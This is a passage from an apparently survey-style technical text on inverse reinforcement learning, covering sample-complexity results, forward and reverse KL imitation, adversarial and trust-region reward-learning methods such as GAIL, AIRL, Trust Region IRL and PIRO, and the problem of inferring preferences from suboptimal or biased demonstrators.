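The expert doesn't have to be optimal for any reward in the class, or visit every state.

Classical large-sample theory gives an expected excess KL of about d/(2n) for d features and n demonstrations, in the deterministic case with a correct reward class. With 15 features, that is 0.075 after 100 demonstrations and 0.00075 after 10,000. This hundredfold increase in data divides the excess by 100, but it would divide the older guarantee's bound by only 10.

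The weights improve more slowly, because the 1/n rate applies to their squared error. In the toll example, the standard error of θ = 0.305 is about 0.125 after 100 trips and 0.0125 after 10,000. Returns also improve more slowly. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.075 allows two policies' expected returns to differ by up to 19% of the possible range, and 0.00075 allows 1.9%. These figures exclude any misfit that more data can't remove. If a driver takes the one-toll route on eight trips in ten and the two-toll route on the others, the divergence is still 0.57 after 10,000 trips.

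A matching lower bound covers the deterministic case with a correct reward class. Even if the true weights are known to lie in a small neighbourhood, every method has, for some weights in that neighbourhood, a squared error of at least order βd/n with probability at least one half, where the error in each direction is weighted by the curvature of the loss. So no method can improve on the new rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors. These results are purely theoretical, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave how they carry over to practical problems to future work.

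### When copying needs less data

Maximum-likelihood cloning also has an error of order d/n if the logarithm of the expert's policy is linear in d features, up to normalisation, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note, drawing on work by Foster and colleagues. Which method is statistically better depends on whether the expert has a simple reward or a simple policy. IRL suits a driver who minimises travel time, because the reward is simple but the correct turn at each junction depends on the whole map. If the driver instead turns right at every red light, cloning is more suitable, because the policy is simple and may not be soft-optimal for any reward based on minutes and tolls.

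Every policy that gives all actions a positive probability is soft-optimal for the reward β log π(a | s). Cloning is therefore equivalent to min-max IRL with rewards of this form, even on a finite log with random outcomes. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) uses this connection in two stages. The first fits the policy by penalised maximum likelihood. The second reconstructs a reward from the soft Bellman equations, using least squares to choose among the many rewards that satisfy them. The paper's bounds on the KL divergence between the estimated policy and the expert's apply to one long record in which each step depends on the last, while the 1/n theorem requires separate trips.

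Cloning's worst case is worse when actions are continuous. Simchowitz and colleagues, cited by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, show that the errors of common cloning methods can then grow exponentially with the length of the task. IRL avoids this if the dynamics are known, the reward that matters is in the class of rewards IRL considers, and the expert's feature averages can be estimated accurately.

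### Forward and reverse KL

Maximum likelihood minimises KL(P_E∥P), the forward KL. The reverse KL, KL(P∥P_E), averages over what the model does and penalises the model for doing things the expert rarely does. Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, point out that the choice matters only when the model can't match the expert exactly, since an exact match makes both divergences zero.

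The coin-tosser from the earlier example is a driver who chooses between the centre and the ring road with equal probability. If a model always takes the centre, the forward KL is infinite, because the model assigns zero probability to half of the driver's trips. The reverse KL is log 2, about 0.69.

A MaxEnt model with minutes and lights as features can't reproduce this driver's route choices. The avenue is halfway between the other two routes on both features, so the model always gives it the geometric mean of their probabilities. The forward KL is lowest, at 0.41, when each route has a probability of one third. The driver never takes the avenue, so the reverse KL for that model is infinite. Minimising the reverse KL instead drives the weights towards infinity, and in the limit the model assigns all the probability to either the centre or the ring road.

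If a fallen tree blocks the avenue, the maximum-likelihood model gets stuck on a third of its trips, while the other model always arrives. But a model that always takes the centre averages 10 minutes and 8 lights per trip, while the driver averages 20 minutes and 4 lights. It therefore loses Abbeel and Ng's guarantee that its return will equal the driver's under every linear reward, and it would be a poor choice for someone who hates traffic lights.

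In *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) argue for reverse KL using the example of a racing driver who steers sometimes left and sometimes right of an obstacle. A cloned policy with a single bell-shaped distribution over steering angles averages the two and hits the obstacle. In one of their tests, an expert chose evenly between two actions. The learner could copy either action or use a mixed policy that sometimes chose a third action, which the expert never took. The learner chose the mixed policy when minimizing forward KL. When minimizing reverse KL, it chose one of the expert's actions, except when the mixed policy's own randomness was high.

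The evidence from harder tasks is weaker. On six simulated control problems, the reverse-KL method ended with higher rewards than the adversarial method GAIL on three and similar rewards on the other three. Both methods needed some of the true reward mixed into training to converge reliably. The demonstrations also showed only one style of behaviour, so these problems didn't test the main argument for reverse KL.

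Two papers give other arguments for reverse KL. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) hypothesizes that concentrating on part of the expert's behaviour helps most when demonstrations are few. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) points out that reverse KL compares actions in the states the learner reaches, which helps with covariate shift, whereas forward KL compares them only in the expert's states.

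However, reverse KL is hard to estimate. Forward KL requires only the expert's trips and the model's own probabilities, both of which are available. Reverse KL also requires the probability that the expert would do what the model does, and ten trips are too few to distinguish a route the expert never takes from one they take once a month. Ke and colleagues warn that an accurate estimate may need exponentially many samples.

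### Minimising the reverse divergence

Arenz and Neumann minimise the reverse KL divergence KL(ρ∥ρ_E), where ρ(s, a) and ρ_E(s, a) are the occupancy measures of the learner and the expert. This resembles ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward log(ρ_E/ρ), except that the reward changes whenever the learner's policy does. A classifier can estimate the reward by learning to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's.

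Suppose the learner currently takes the centre 90% of the time and the ring road 10%, while the expert splits evenly. The reward is log(0.5/0.9) = −0.59 for the centre and log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 for the ring road. A learner that fully maximises this reward always takes the ring road, which raises the reverse KL from 0.37 to 0.69. Adversarial methods, covered in the next section, therefore need small updates.

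The solution is to freeze the previous policy π̃ and its occupancy measure ρ̃, and then maximise

E_π[log(ρ_E(s, a)/ρ̃(s, a)) + log π̃(a | s) − log π(a | s)]

The first two terms are now a fixed reward, and the third adds the causal entropy. In the example, the fixed reward is log 0.5 for both routes, so the best policy splits evenly and matches the expert at once. Longer tasks take several rounds, because the ratio also depends on which states each policy visits. Each round has three steps:

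1. Train a classifier on the expert's behaviour and the current policy's to estimate the ratio.
2. Improve the policy on the fixed reward plus entropy.
3. Make the result the new π̃.

The negated objective is an upper bound on the reverse KL and equals it at π = π̃. Any improvement in the objective therefore brings the learner closer to the expert, however large the update, provided that the estimated ratio is exact. This is a strong assumption, which adversarial methods also make. The method is guaranteed to converge to a stationary point, so a policy with a single peak may converge to either of the expert's two routes.

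The method also produces a reward that can train a new learner. Once the original learner matches the expert, the fixed reward becomes log π_E(a | s), for which the expert's policy is soft-optimal, whereas log(ρ_E/ρ) is zero everywhere and provides no training signal. The fixed reward generally doesn't carry over to an environment with different dynamics. Arenz and Neumann show that adversarial IRL (AIRL), a 2018 method, already follows this scheme. AIRL was originally justified as a form of maximum likelihood, but its gradient agrees with the maximum-likelihood gradient only once the learner matches the expert perfectly. The general version of the scheme can also compare observations such as hand positions, so a robot can learn from a person whose joints differ from its own. An earlier outline, *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Distribution Matching*, combined the approach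 with a learning algorithm that reuses old experience, to reduce the number of trials on a real robot.

Arenz and Neumann tested a version that learns from recorded data alone on four simulated robots, with up to 50 demonstrations. It appeared to outperform both cloning and ValueDICE, an earlier reverse-KL method. On one robot, its best setting used 10,000 policy updates per round, while ValueDICE used one. This fits the theory that large updates are safe. They caution that they designed the comparison to show that the method works in this very different way, not that it has a practical advantage.

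## How is the reward learned in large environments?

The gradient for the reward weights is the expert's feature averages minus the model's, and the model's averages come from the policy that is soft-optimal for the current weights. Every exact gradient step therefore requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem, and each step changes the weights, so the next step requires solving a new one. On a road network, solving each problem takes one backward and one forward pass through the states. A walking robot's states can't be listed and swept through this way, and training a policy for each new reward can take tens of millions of simulated steps.

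*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) describes the classical IRL algorithms as dual ascent. The reward weights are the multipliers of the matching constraints, and dual ascent alternates between solving the problem with the multipliers fixed and adjusting the multipliers. This works well when the first step takes little compute, but in IRL that step is reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of compute in large environments.

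### Richer rewards and better samples

Early work on larger problems first replaced the linear reward. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a neural network r_θ(s) instead of a weighted sum of features. By the chain rule, the gradient of the likelihood is

∇L(θ) = Σ (expert's visits to s − model's visits to s) × ∇r_θ(s)

where the sum runs over states. The first factor gives the direction in which the reward of each state should change, and backpropagation converts this into changes to the network's weights.

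One benchmark was a grid of red and blue cells. A cell's reward was positive if exactly four of the nine cells in the block around it were blue, negative if exactly five were, and zero otherwise. No weighted sum of the nine colours can represent this, because a single extra blue cell can turn the best reward into the worst. The network learned this reward better than linear MaxEnt IRL and a method based on Gaussian processes did, from demonstrations in which 30% of the actions were random. On another benchmark, with a smoother reward, the Gaussian process method needed fewer demonstrations than the network. Each iteration of training the network still ran value iteration to convergence with known transition probabilities, so the inner loop took as much computation as before.

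RE-IRL needs no transition probabilities because it reweights recorded trajectories. However, the number of trajectories it needs grows roughly with the exponential of the KL divergence from the model to the sampling policy, and that divergence grows as θ changes. Guided cost learning (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) keeps retraining the sampling policy on the current reward and collecting new trajectories. The sampling policy doesn't have to be optimal, since importance weights correct for the remaining difference between it and the model.

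In the earlier example with 40 junctions, the target behaviour turned left 75% of the time, and a sampler that chose each turn by tossing a coin needed about 190 trajectories by this rule. If training has brought the sampler to 70% left turns, the number needed falls to 1.3. Ho and Ermon note that guided cost learning uses few samples but requires repeatedly refitted linear models to approximate the dynamics well.

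### A classifier in place of the reward

GAIL, Ho and Ermon's method, trains a policy to imitate the expert without recovering a lasting reward. Ho and Ermon show that if the reward can be any function of states and actions, IRL followed by reinforcement learning produces a policy with the same occupancy measure as the expert. A learner can therefore try to match the occupancy measure directly. To match a short log of expert behaviour exactly, it would have to avoid every state missing from the log, so GAIL minimises a divergence that a classifier can estimate.

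Let ρ and ρ_E be the occupancy measures of the learner and the expert, scaled to add up to one. The classifier, or discriminator, receives a state-action pair and outputs D(s, a), the probability that the pair came from the learner. Its training maximises

Σ ρ(s, a) log D(s, a) + Σ ρ_E(s, a) log(1 − D(s, a))

Setting the derivative to zero for each pair gives ρ/D = ρ_E/(1 − D), so the best classifier is D = ρ/(ρ + ρ_E). Putting this back into the objective gives

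KL(ρ∥m) + KL(ρ_E∥m) − 2 log 2, with m = (ρ + ρ_E)/2

The sum of the two KL terms is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which many texts define with an extra factor of ½. It is zero only when the learner matches the expert, and it stays finite even if they never do the same thing.

With D fixed, only the first term of the objective depends on the policy. Lowering it is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward −log D(s, a), and GAIL can add an entropy bonus. Because D is optimal, small changes in D have no first-order effect on the objective. A small policy step that raises the average of −log D therefore lowers the divergence.

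This holds only near the current policy. In the earlier example, where the expert splits evenly between two routes and the learner takes the centre 90% of the time, a small step to 80% lowers the divergence from 0.20 to 0.10. Fully maximising the reward overshoots again and raises the divergence to 0.43. GAIL therefore uses a trust region, which caps the KL divergence between successive policies, and updates the classifier after each policy update. Once the learner matches the expert, D is ½ everywhere and the reward no longer distinguishes between actions.

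On simulated robots, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, whatever the number of demonstrations. It matched the expert on a humanoid with 3D movement, where cloning never exceeded 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on one task, reaching for a target with an arm. GAIL used about as many simulated steps as it had taken to train the experts from the true reward. In total, it therefore takes about as much work as one reinforcement learning run, instead of one run per gradient step.

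Adversarial IRL (AIRL), a 2018 method by Fu, Luo and Levine, builds a reward into the classifier. As Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it, the probability that a pair came from the expert takes the form

exp(F) / (exp(F) + π(a | s)), with F = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The learner's policy π is known, so training adjusts only g and h. When the learner matches the expert, the classifier should output ½, which requires F = log π(a | s). In a deterministic environment, a soft-optimal policy satisfies log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γV(s′) − V(s), so one solution is g = r and h = V. Other solutions exist because g can include part of γV(s′) − V(s). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that AIRL recovers the reward only under strong conditions, such as deterministic transitions and a reward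 that depends only on the state.

### Searching over values

IQ-Learn, a 2021 method by Garg and colleagues, needs neither a classifier nor an inner loop. Any function Q(s, a) determines V and a policy through the soft Bellman equations, and rearranging the first of them gives the reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)]

This policy is soft-optimal for this reward for any Q, so the method can change Q directly without having to solve for a policy.

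Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, show that IQ-Learn's objective is a regularised version of

E_E[Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t)] − E[V(s_0)]

Substituting for r combines the V terms at successive steps and leaves the expected sum of γ^t log π(a_t | s_t) over the expert's trips. Without the regulariser, and with an unrestricted Q, maximising this sum is behavioural cloning. IQ-Learn differs because its regulariser acts on the implied reward r, which links the action in one state to the value of the next state.

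With continuous actions, V is hard to compute, so a separate algorithm has to train the policy. Extracting r from Q also requires a model of the dynamics, to average V over the next states. Q itself mixes the reward with the dynamics, so it is less useful if the dynamics change.

### A partial policy update and a corrected reward

Trust Region IRL (Diwan et al., ICML 2026) keeps an explicit reward and the logic of dual ascent, but moves the policy only partway toward the optimum for each updated reward. The resulting policy can be exactly optimal for a smaller change in the reward.

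The method maximises the policy's causal entropy minus κ KL(ρ∥ρ_E), the reverse KL between occupancy measures, where a large κ puts more weight on matching the expert. At the optimum, the reward is κ log(ρ_E/ρ). The algorithm starts with a reward r of zero and a uniform policy, which is soft-optimal for it. Each round then has four steps:

1. Run the current policy π_i, and train a classifier to estimate the log ratio d = log(ρ_E/ρ_i).
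2. Form a trial reward r̃ = (1 − ε)r_i + εκd, where ε is the step size.
3. Improve the policy on r̃ plus entropy, while keeping its average KL divergence from π_i below a limit. The multiplier of this constraint is η.
4. Replace the trial reward with r_{i+1} = (1 − ε′)r_i + ε′κd, where ε′ = ε/(1 + η).

The new policy is exactly soft-optimal for r_{i+1}, so the next round again starts with a matching reward and policy. If the KL limit has no effect, η is zero and the reward needs no correction.

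For example, suppose a driver takes the centre on 80% of days and the ring road on the others, and the algorithm starts with a policy that chooses each route half the time. With κ = 10 and ε = 0.5, the first log ratios are 0.47 and −0.92, and the trial rewards are 2.35 and −4.58. A policy fully optimised for these rewards would take the centre 99.9% of the time. Its reverse KL from the driver would be 0.22, no better than the starting policy's. A KL limit of 0.057 instead stops the policy at 67%, with η = 9. The corrected step is 0.05, and the corrected rewards are 0.235 and −0.458. These rewards differ by log 2, so the 67% policy, with its odds of two to one, is exactly soft-optimal for them. Its reverse KL from the driver is 0.05.

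The proof starts from the objective in step 3, with the constraint attached by its multiplier:

E_π[r̃ − log π − η(log π − log π_i)]

This equals (1 + η) times

E_π[(r̃ + η log π_i)/(1 + η) − log π]

which is an ordinary reward plus entropy. The new policy is therefore soft-optimal for (r̃ + η log π_i)/(1 + η). Since π_i was soft-optimal for r_i,

log π_i(a | s) = r_i(s, a) + γ E[V_i(s′)] − V_i(s)

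Over a whole trajectory, the discounted V terms cancel on average except for −V_i(s_0), which no policy can influence, so r_i can replace log π_i. Then

(r̃ + ηr_i)/(1 + η) = (1 − ε/(1 + η))r_i + (ε/(1 + η))κd

which is r_{i+1}.

Diwan and colleagues also show that the reward update is an ascent direction for the dual objective. The inner product of the update and the gradient is proportional to the sum of two KL divergences, so it can't be negative. This guarantees improvement for small enough steps. They note that a large ε can speed up convergence but removes the guarantee.

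In practice, a neural network only approximates the log ratio. The exact reward also depends on every classifier trained so far, so the algorithm keeps about a hundred recent ones and fits a network to approximate the rest. The best-performing version enforces the KL limit separately in each state and uses the largest multiplier it finds, which departs slightly from the theory.

### What the experiments found

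Diwan and colleagues tested Trust Region IRL on five standard simulated robots, a four-legged Unitree Go2, and a Unitree G1 humanoid that had to walk and run. Most tasks had 30 demonstrations from a policy trained on the true reward. The G1 data came from motion capture and contained no actions. They compared the method with GAIL, AIRL, AMP and NEAR, which learn from a discriminator or an energy function, and with LSIQ, a successor of IQ-Learn. They ran each method 20 times per task.

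Trust Region IRL scored 0.788 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1, averaged over the middle half of the runs. GAIL, the best of the other methods, scored 0.330, which gives the 2.4-fold gain in the paper's abstract. A version of Trust Region IRL that follows the theory more closely, with a fixed penalty on the KL divergence, scored 0.629 and did poorly on the humanoid. GAIL also performed poorly with the same mechanism for enforcing trust regions, so that mechanism alone doesn't explain the gain. Trust Region IRL used about seven times as much memory as GAIL and, in one task, took 60% longer per simulated step.

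GAIL may have scored low partly because the test was stricter. Some tasks end when the robot falls, so a learned reward that is positive everywhere encourages the robot to stay upright, whatever the expert did. To remove such biases, Diwan and colleagues had every method learn a reward for the state after a fall.

They then froze the learned rewards and trained new policies on them from scratch, first in the original environment and then in one with different dynamics:

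| Change in dynamics | Trust Region IRL, original | AIRL, original | Trust Region IRL, changed | AIRL, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze flipped | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| Ant's front legs shortened and disabled | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| Half-Cheetah in a headwind | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Half-Cheetah in Martian gravity | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

AIRL's low scores in the original environments suggest that its rewards depended on the policy trained alongside them. But for these tests, Trust Region IRL used a reward linear in learned features, and suitable features can make a reward transfer better. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the features from that of the algorithm. Even with these features, the reward lost more than half its value in Martian gravity.

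### Limiting the change in the reward

Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization (PIRO), which Chen and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, limits how much the reward can change in each round. Its goal is to raise the log-likelihood ℓ(θ) of the expert's behaviour, which equals the expert's expected reward minus the expected soft value at the start.

Computing ℓ for a new reward requires a new optimal policy. A cheaper substitute, ℓ_old(θ), scores the new reward with the old policy. The two functions have the same value and slope at the current weights. Chen and colleagues prove that elsewhere

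ℓ(θ) ≥ ℓ_old(θ) − C × (largest change in the reward of any state-action pair)

The right-hand side equals ℓ at the current weights, so any new weights that raise it also raise ℓ by at least as much. Repeatedly maximising it therefore never lowers the likelihood. This guarantee assumes exact policy optimisation, so the theoretical version still needs the full inner loop.

The constant C is so large that the theoretical version never changes the reward. If no reward changes by more than Δ, ℓ_old can gain at most 2Δ/(1 − γ), because each occupancy measure sums to 1/(1 − γ). But C is greater than 2|A|/(1 − γ)², where |A| is the number of actions, so the penalty is always larger than the gain. In CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task, C is about 111,374, while the gain is at most 20 per unit of change. A small enough gradient step can still raise the likelihood, but the theorem doesn't specify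 how small it has to be.

The practical algorithm uses a much weaker penalty. It measures the change in reward over sampled state-action pairs, raising the penalty when the change exceeds a target and lowering it when the change is well below the target. It also replaces the exact policy optimisation with a few rounds of soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The monotonic guarantee doesn't cover this version, so the evidence for it is experimental.

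Those experiments compared PIRO with up to twelve other methods on nine simulated tasks, mostly with a single demonstration. PIRO had the highest average return on eight of them. For the four-legged Ant, it scored 5,967, against 5,926 for the expert and 5,383 for the best alternative. In the largest of three mazes, it scored 8.8, against 11.5 for the expert and 3.4 for the best alternative. The hardest task was turning a pen with a robot hand, where PIRO scored 254 and the expert 1,063. Each average comes from five runs. An iteration of PIRO took 96 to 178 seconds, compared with 3 to 14 for GAIL. In another test, a reward learned for landing a spacecraft in still air also produced a policy that usually landed it in wind.

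Chen and colleagues also modelled a group of meerkats in a zoo, using twenty annotated 12-minute videos. The state recorded which of ten zones a meerkat was in and how many others were near or far. The 25 actions were 15 behaviours plus moves to each zone. All the animals shared one policy. A meerkat's true reward is unknown, so they tested how closely simulated animals matched the real frequencies of visits to each zone. PIRO had the lowest error, followed by AIRL and IQ-Learn. This is evidence about the policy, but it doesn't show that the learned reward is correct, because many different rewards could produce the same visits.

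### Classification and regression without a simulator

All the adversarial and trust-region methods above run their policies during training, which may be impossible with patients or zoo animals. Some earlier methods avoided this by treating IRL as classification. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes SCIRL, which learns reward weights by training a classifier to predict the expert's actions. The classifier scores each action by its Q value, computed from the expert's feature expectations.

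*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proposes a more general method, GenPQR. A classifier first estimates the expert's policy, and u(s, a) = log π(a | s) is then one reward for which that policy is soft-optimal. Every other such reward has the form

r(s, a) = u(s, a) + c(s) − γ E[c(s′)]

for some function c of the state. The user picks one by supplying a normalisation, which fixes the average reward in each state under a chosen policy μ at a known value g(s). In the simplest case, μ always takes an "anchor" action, such as doing nothing, whose reward is zero.

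Averaging the formula for r over μ and setting the result to g(s) shows that −c is the value function of μ under the reward u − g. So the second stage only has to evaluate one fixed policy:

Q(s, a) = u(s, a) − g(s) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)], with a′ drawn from μ

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ μ(a′ | s)Q(s, a′) + g(s)

The first equation is linear in Q and contains no maximum or log-sum-exp. A series of ordinary regressions on recorded transitions can solve it, each using the previous estimate of Q on the right-hand side.

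In the toll-road network, the expert takes the bridge with probability 0.762 and, at the junction beyond it, the tunnel with probability 0.576. If toll-free roads have zero reward and there is no discounting, the anchor policy has a value of log 0.238 = −1.434 at the start and log 0.424 = −0.857 at the junction. For the bridge, Q = log 0.762 − 0.857 = −1.129, and subtracting the starting value of −1.434 gives a reward of 0.305. The tunnel's reward is log 0.576 + 0.857 ≈ 0.305. Both match the weight that MaxEnt IRL found for one toll, but this calculation needed no search over rewards.

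The data can't show whether the normalisation is true. If free roads have different rewards in different places, the learned reward still explains the expert's choices but may be misleading once the roads change. Any normalisation gives the same difference in value between two policies under the same dynamics and discount factor, and even u is enough for that comparison. The method also needs every action to have a positive probability. Its error bound grows as the rarest action becomes less likely, so an almost perfectly consistent expert is a difficult case.

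In simulations with a known zero-reward anchor, GenPQR recovered rewards more accurately than DeepPQR, an earlier method that learns from the anchor action's transitions. With 200 trajectories and a rarely used anchor, GenPQR's mean squared error was 0.91 and DeepPQR's was 2.60. The errors were closer, at 0.60 and 0.70, with 2,500 trajectories and a commonly used anchor. When the number of actions rose to 40, DeepPQR's error exceeded 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. The first two comparisons tested only the second stage, because AIRL supplied the policy estimate.

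The methods differ in what they need besides demonstrations, which here include the states that follow each action:

| Method | Also needs | Work for each reward update |
|---|---|---|
| Deep MaxEnt IRL | Known transition probabilities | Solve the whole problem |
| Guided cost learning | A simulator or robot | Improve the sampler and reweight its trajectories |
| GAIL, AIRL | A simulator or robot | Take a small policy step |
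| IQ-Learn | Nothing more in principle, though its tests above used a simulator | Update Q |
| Trust Region IRL | A simulator or robot | Make a limited policy update and correct the reward |
| PIRO | A simulator or robot | Run a few rounds of policy training |
| GenPQR | A normalisation | None, since it computes the reward once |

With a simulator, the learner can try actions the expert rarely takes and see what happens, whereas GenPQR has to extrapolate from the few examples in the log. GenPQR also postpones some of the computation. Its classifier already imitates the expert in the original environment, but using the learned reward under new dynamics still requires running reinforcement learning there.

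## Must the demonstrated behaviour be optimal?

Papers disagree about whether maximum-entropy IRL needs an optimal expert. He, Han and colleagues (2026) write in *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that IRL assumes optimal or near-optimal behaviour. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes MaxEnt IRL as able to handle suboptimal experts because it doesn't assume optimality. Boularias and colleagues say in their abstract that IRL assumes the expert acts optimally, but later note that RE-IRL doesn't require this.

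Asking what the user wants from the method resolves most of the disagreement. Someone who only wants a policy as good as the expert's doesn't need to assume the expert is optimal, because Abbeel and Ng's guarantee for matching feature averages and the minimax theorem about forecasts both cover bad experts too. But the learned policy inherits the expert's failings. If the driver averages 29 minutes on a trip that could take 20, the learned policy also averages 29.

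Interpreting θ as the expert's preferences requires the much stronger assumption that the expert is Boltzmann-rational, which in MCE IRL means choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q is the soft value. Such an expert makes mistakes, but in a given state the probability of a mistake depends only on how much value it loses, and larger losses are less likely.

The optimal policy for the learned reward θ may earn less than the expert under the expert's true reward, unless the two rewards rank policies similarly. Under θ, it earns at least as much as the expert, because no policy earns more.

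PaySeqGen, built by He and colleagues, learns from records of fraudulent payments and generates new sequences for training fraud detectors. These sequences only have to resemble the recorded ones, so for this use the fraudsters' choices don't have to be optimal. PaySeqGen also gives analysts reward weights to interpret, including one for switching cards on the same device after a rejection. That weight measures a preference only if the fraudsters are roughly Boltzmann-rational. Otherwise it describes a habit, which may still be useful for an analyst to know.

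### Outperforming noisy demonstrations

Ziebart and colleagues (2010) tested whether a learned reward could improve on poor demonstrations. They used a simulated helicopter whose motion was a linear function of its state and controls, plus random disturbances. By noisily sampling actions from an optimal hovering controller, they produced five suboptimal trajectories of 100 steps. They trained MCE IRL and maximum-margin planning on these, computed the optimal controller for each learned cost, and scored both controllers by the true cost.

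The controller from MCE IRL did at least as well as the demonstrations and often better. The controller from maximum-margin planning did poorly because no cost function has an optimal trajectory with the features of the noisy flights.

The first result has a guarantee that depends on the cost being quadratic. At each step, the cost is a weighted sum of squares and products of the state variables, plus a similar sum for the controls. These squares and products are the features, so by Abbeel and Ng's argument the MCE policy has the same expected true cost as the demonstrations.

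In soft value iteration, Q(s, a) is then a quadratic function of the action, so exp(Q(s, a)) is a bell curve. It peaks at the action that ordinary optimal control would choose for the learned cost, and its width is the same in every state. With continuous actions, the log-sum-exp becomes the log of an integral. Here that differs from the maximum of Q over actions only by a constant, so the same holds at every earlier step. The MCE policy is therefore the optimal controller for the learned cost, with random noise added to its actions.

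Now remove that noise. Because the dynamics are linear, the helicopter's average path stays the same and only the scatter around it shrinks. The average of a squared deviation is its squared mean plus its variance, so removing the noise can't raise the expected cost, provided that the true cost never rewards deviations. This gives

true cost of the optimal controller ≤ true cost of the MCE policy = true cost of the demonstrations

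In one dimension, suppose the demonstrations miss the target by half a metre (root mean square). The fitted weight on squared distance is −2, and the MCE policy misses by the same amount, but the optimal controller for this reward goes straight to the target.

The test gave the learner two advantages that it would not generally have. The errors were random noise around optimal actions, which is close to what the model assumes. The designers also supplied the target, since every feature measured deviations from the hovering point.

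### Noise and weak preference look alike

Suppose one driver takes the better of two routes on 90% of trips and another takes it on 60%. The fitted difference in reward between the routes is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, for the first driver and log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, for the second, so the second driver seems to care much less about which route they take.

But these numbers assume the same noise level for both drivers. With an entropy weight β, the probabilities are proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/β), so the logged trips determine only the ratio of the reward difference to β. The second driver might have a difference of 0.41 and a β of 1, or a difference of 2.20 and a β of 5.4. Multiplying the reward and β by the same number changes no probability, so we can't learn from more trips whether this driver cares less or errs more. The driver may also have reasons the observer can't see, as in the economic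 model that Rawat and Rust describe.

A chauffeur who optimises the learned reward takes the better route in either case. The difference matters when we weigh one person's preferences against another's. Suppose the two drivers share a car and want different routes. If β is 1 for both, the first driver's preference outweighs the second's, 2.20 to 0.41. If the second driver cares just as much but makes more mistakes, their preferences count equally.

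The noise level can also vary from place to place for the same driver. Bui, Mai and Jaillet (2022), in *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of taxi drivers who choose more carefully in some parts of a city than in others. Their method replaces the single β with a function β(s) of the state and learns it together with the reward:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/β(s))

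Bui and colleagues show that this is equivalent to maximising a reward while limiting the policy's KL divergence from uniformly random choice, with each state's divergence weighted by β(s). A high β(s) keeps the policy nearly random in that state. The weighted method outperformed earlier algorithms in their experiments on both human and simulated demonstrations.

Suppose a driver takes the faster route 90% of the time downtown and 60% of the time in the suburbs, and it saves ten minutes in both places. If minutes are the only feature and the log contains equally many choices from each area, a model with one noise level predicts 75% everywhere. The weighted model can fit both percentages by making β 5.4 times as high in the suburbs. The extra function is learnable here because ten minutes must have the same value in both places. If the modeller also lets the value of a minute vary by area,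 the data can't show whether that value or β accounts for the difference in behaviour.

### When the errors are systematic

Random errors make preferences look weaker, but the better option remains the more common one. Systematic errors can reverse the apparent preference.

Consider a driver who only wants short trips. The motorway takes 20 minutes and the town road takes 30, but the driver wrongly believes that the motorway takes 40. The driver therefore takes the town road on 90% of trips and averages 29 minutes. An observer who knows the true times fits a weight θ to minutes:

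θ × (30 − 20) = log(0.9/0.1), so θ = 0.22

According to the model, the driver enjoys every extra minute at the wheel. More trips of the same kind would make this estimate more precise without correcting it. If the observer used the 40 minutes that the driver expects, the same calculation would give −0.22, the correct weight. But the observer can't tell from the log what the driver believes, because the log is equally consistent with a driver who knows the true times and dislikes motorways.

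The consequences depend on how the observer uses the model. A policy that only matches the feature average takes 29 minutes on average, as the driver does. A chauffeur who optimises the learned reward always takes the 30-minute road. In a new city with routes of 15 and 60 minutes, the chauffeur would choose the 60-minute one.

People make many systematic errors. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites an experiment on anchoring in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so even someone who knows about the bias can't easily correct for it.

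### Can an algorithm learn the errors too?

One could try to infer a person's preferences and errors together. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward r and a planner g, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, including mistakes. An observer who knows the person's policy π perfectly then looks for a pair (r, g) with g(r) = π.

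For a driver who always takes the town road, at least four pairs fit:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Short trips are good | Plans well, but thinks the motorway is slow |
| Zero everywhere | Takes the town road whatever the reward |
| 1 for what the driver does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Long trips are good | Flips the sign of the reward, then plans like the first driver |

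Their first theorem states that every reward is compatible with every policy. To prove this for any reward r and policy π, let g be the planner that returns π whatever the reward is.

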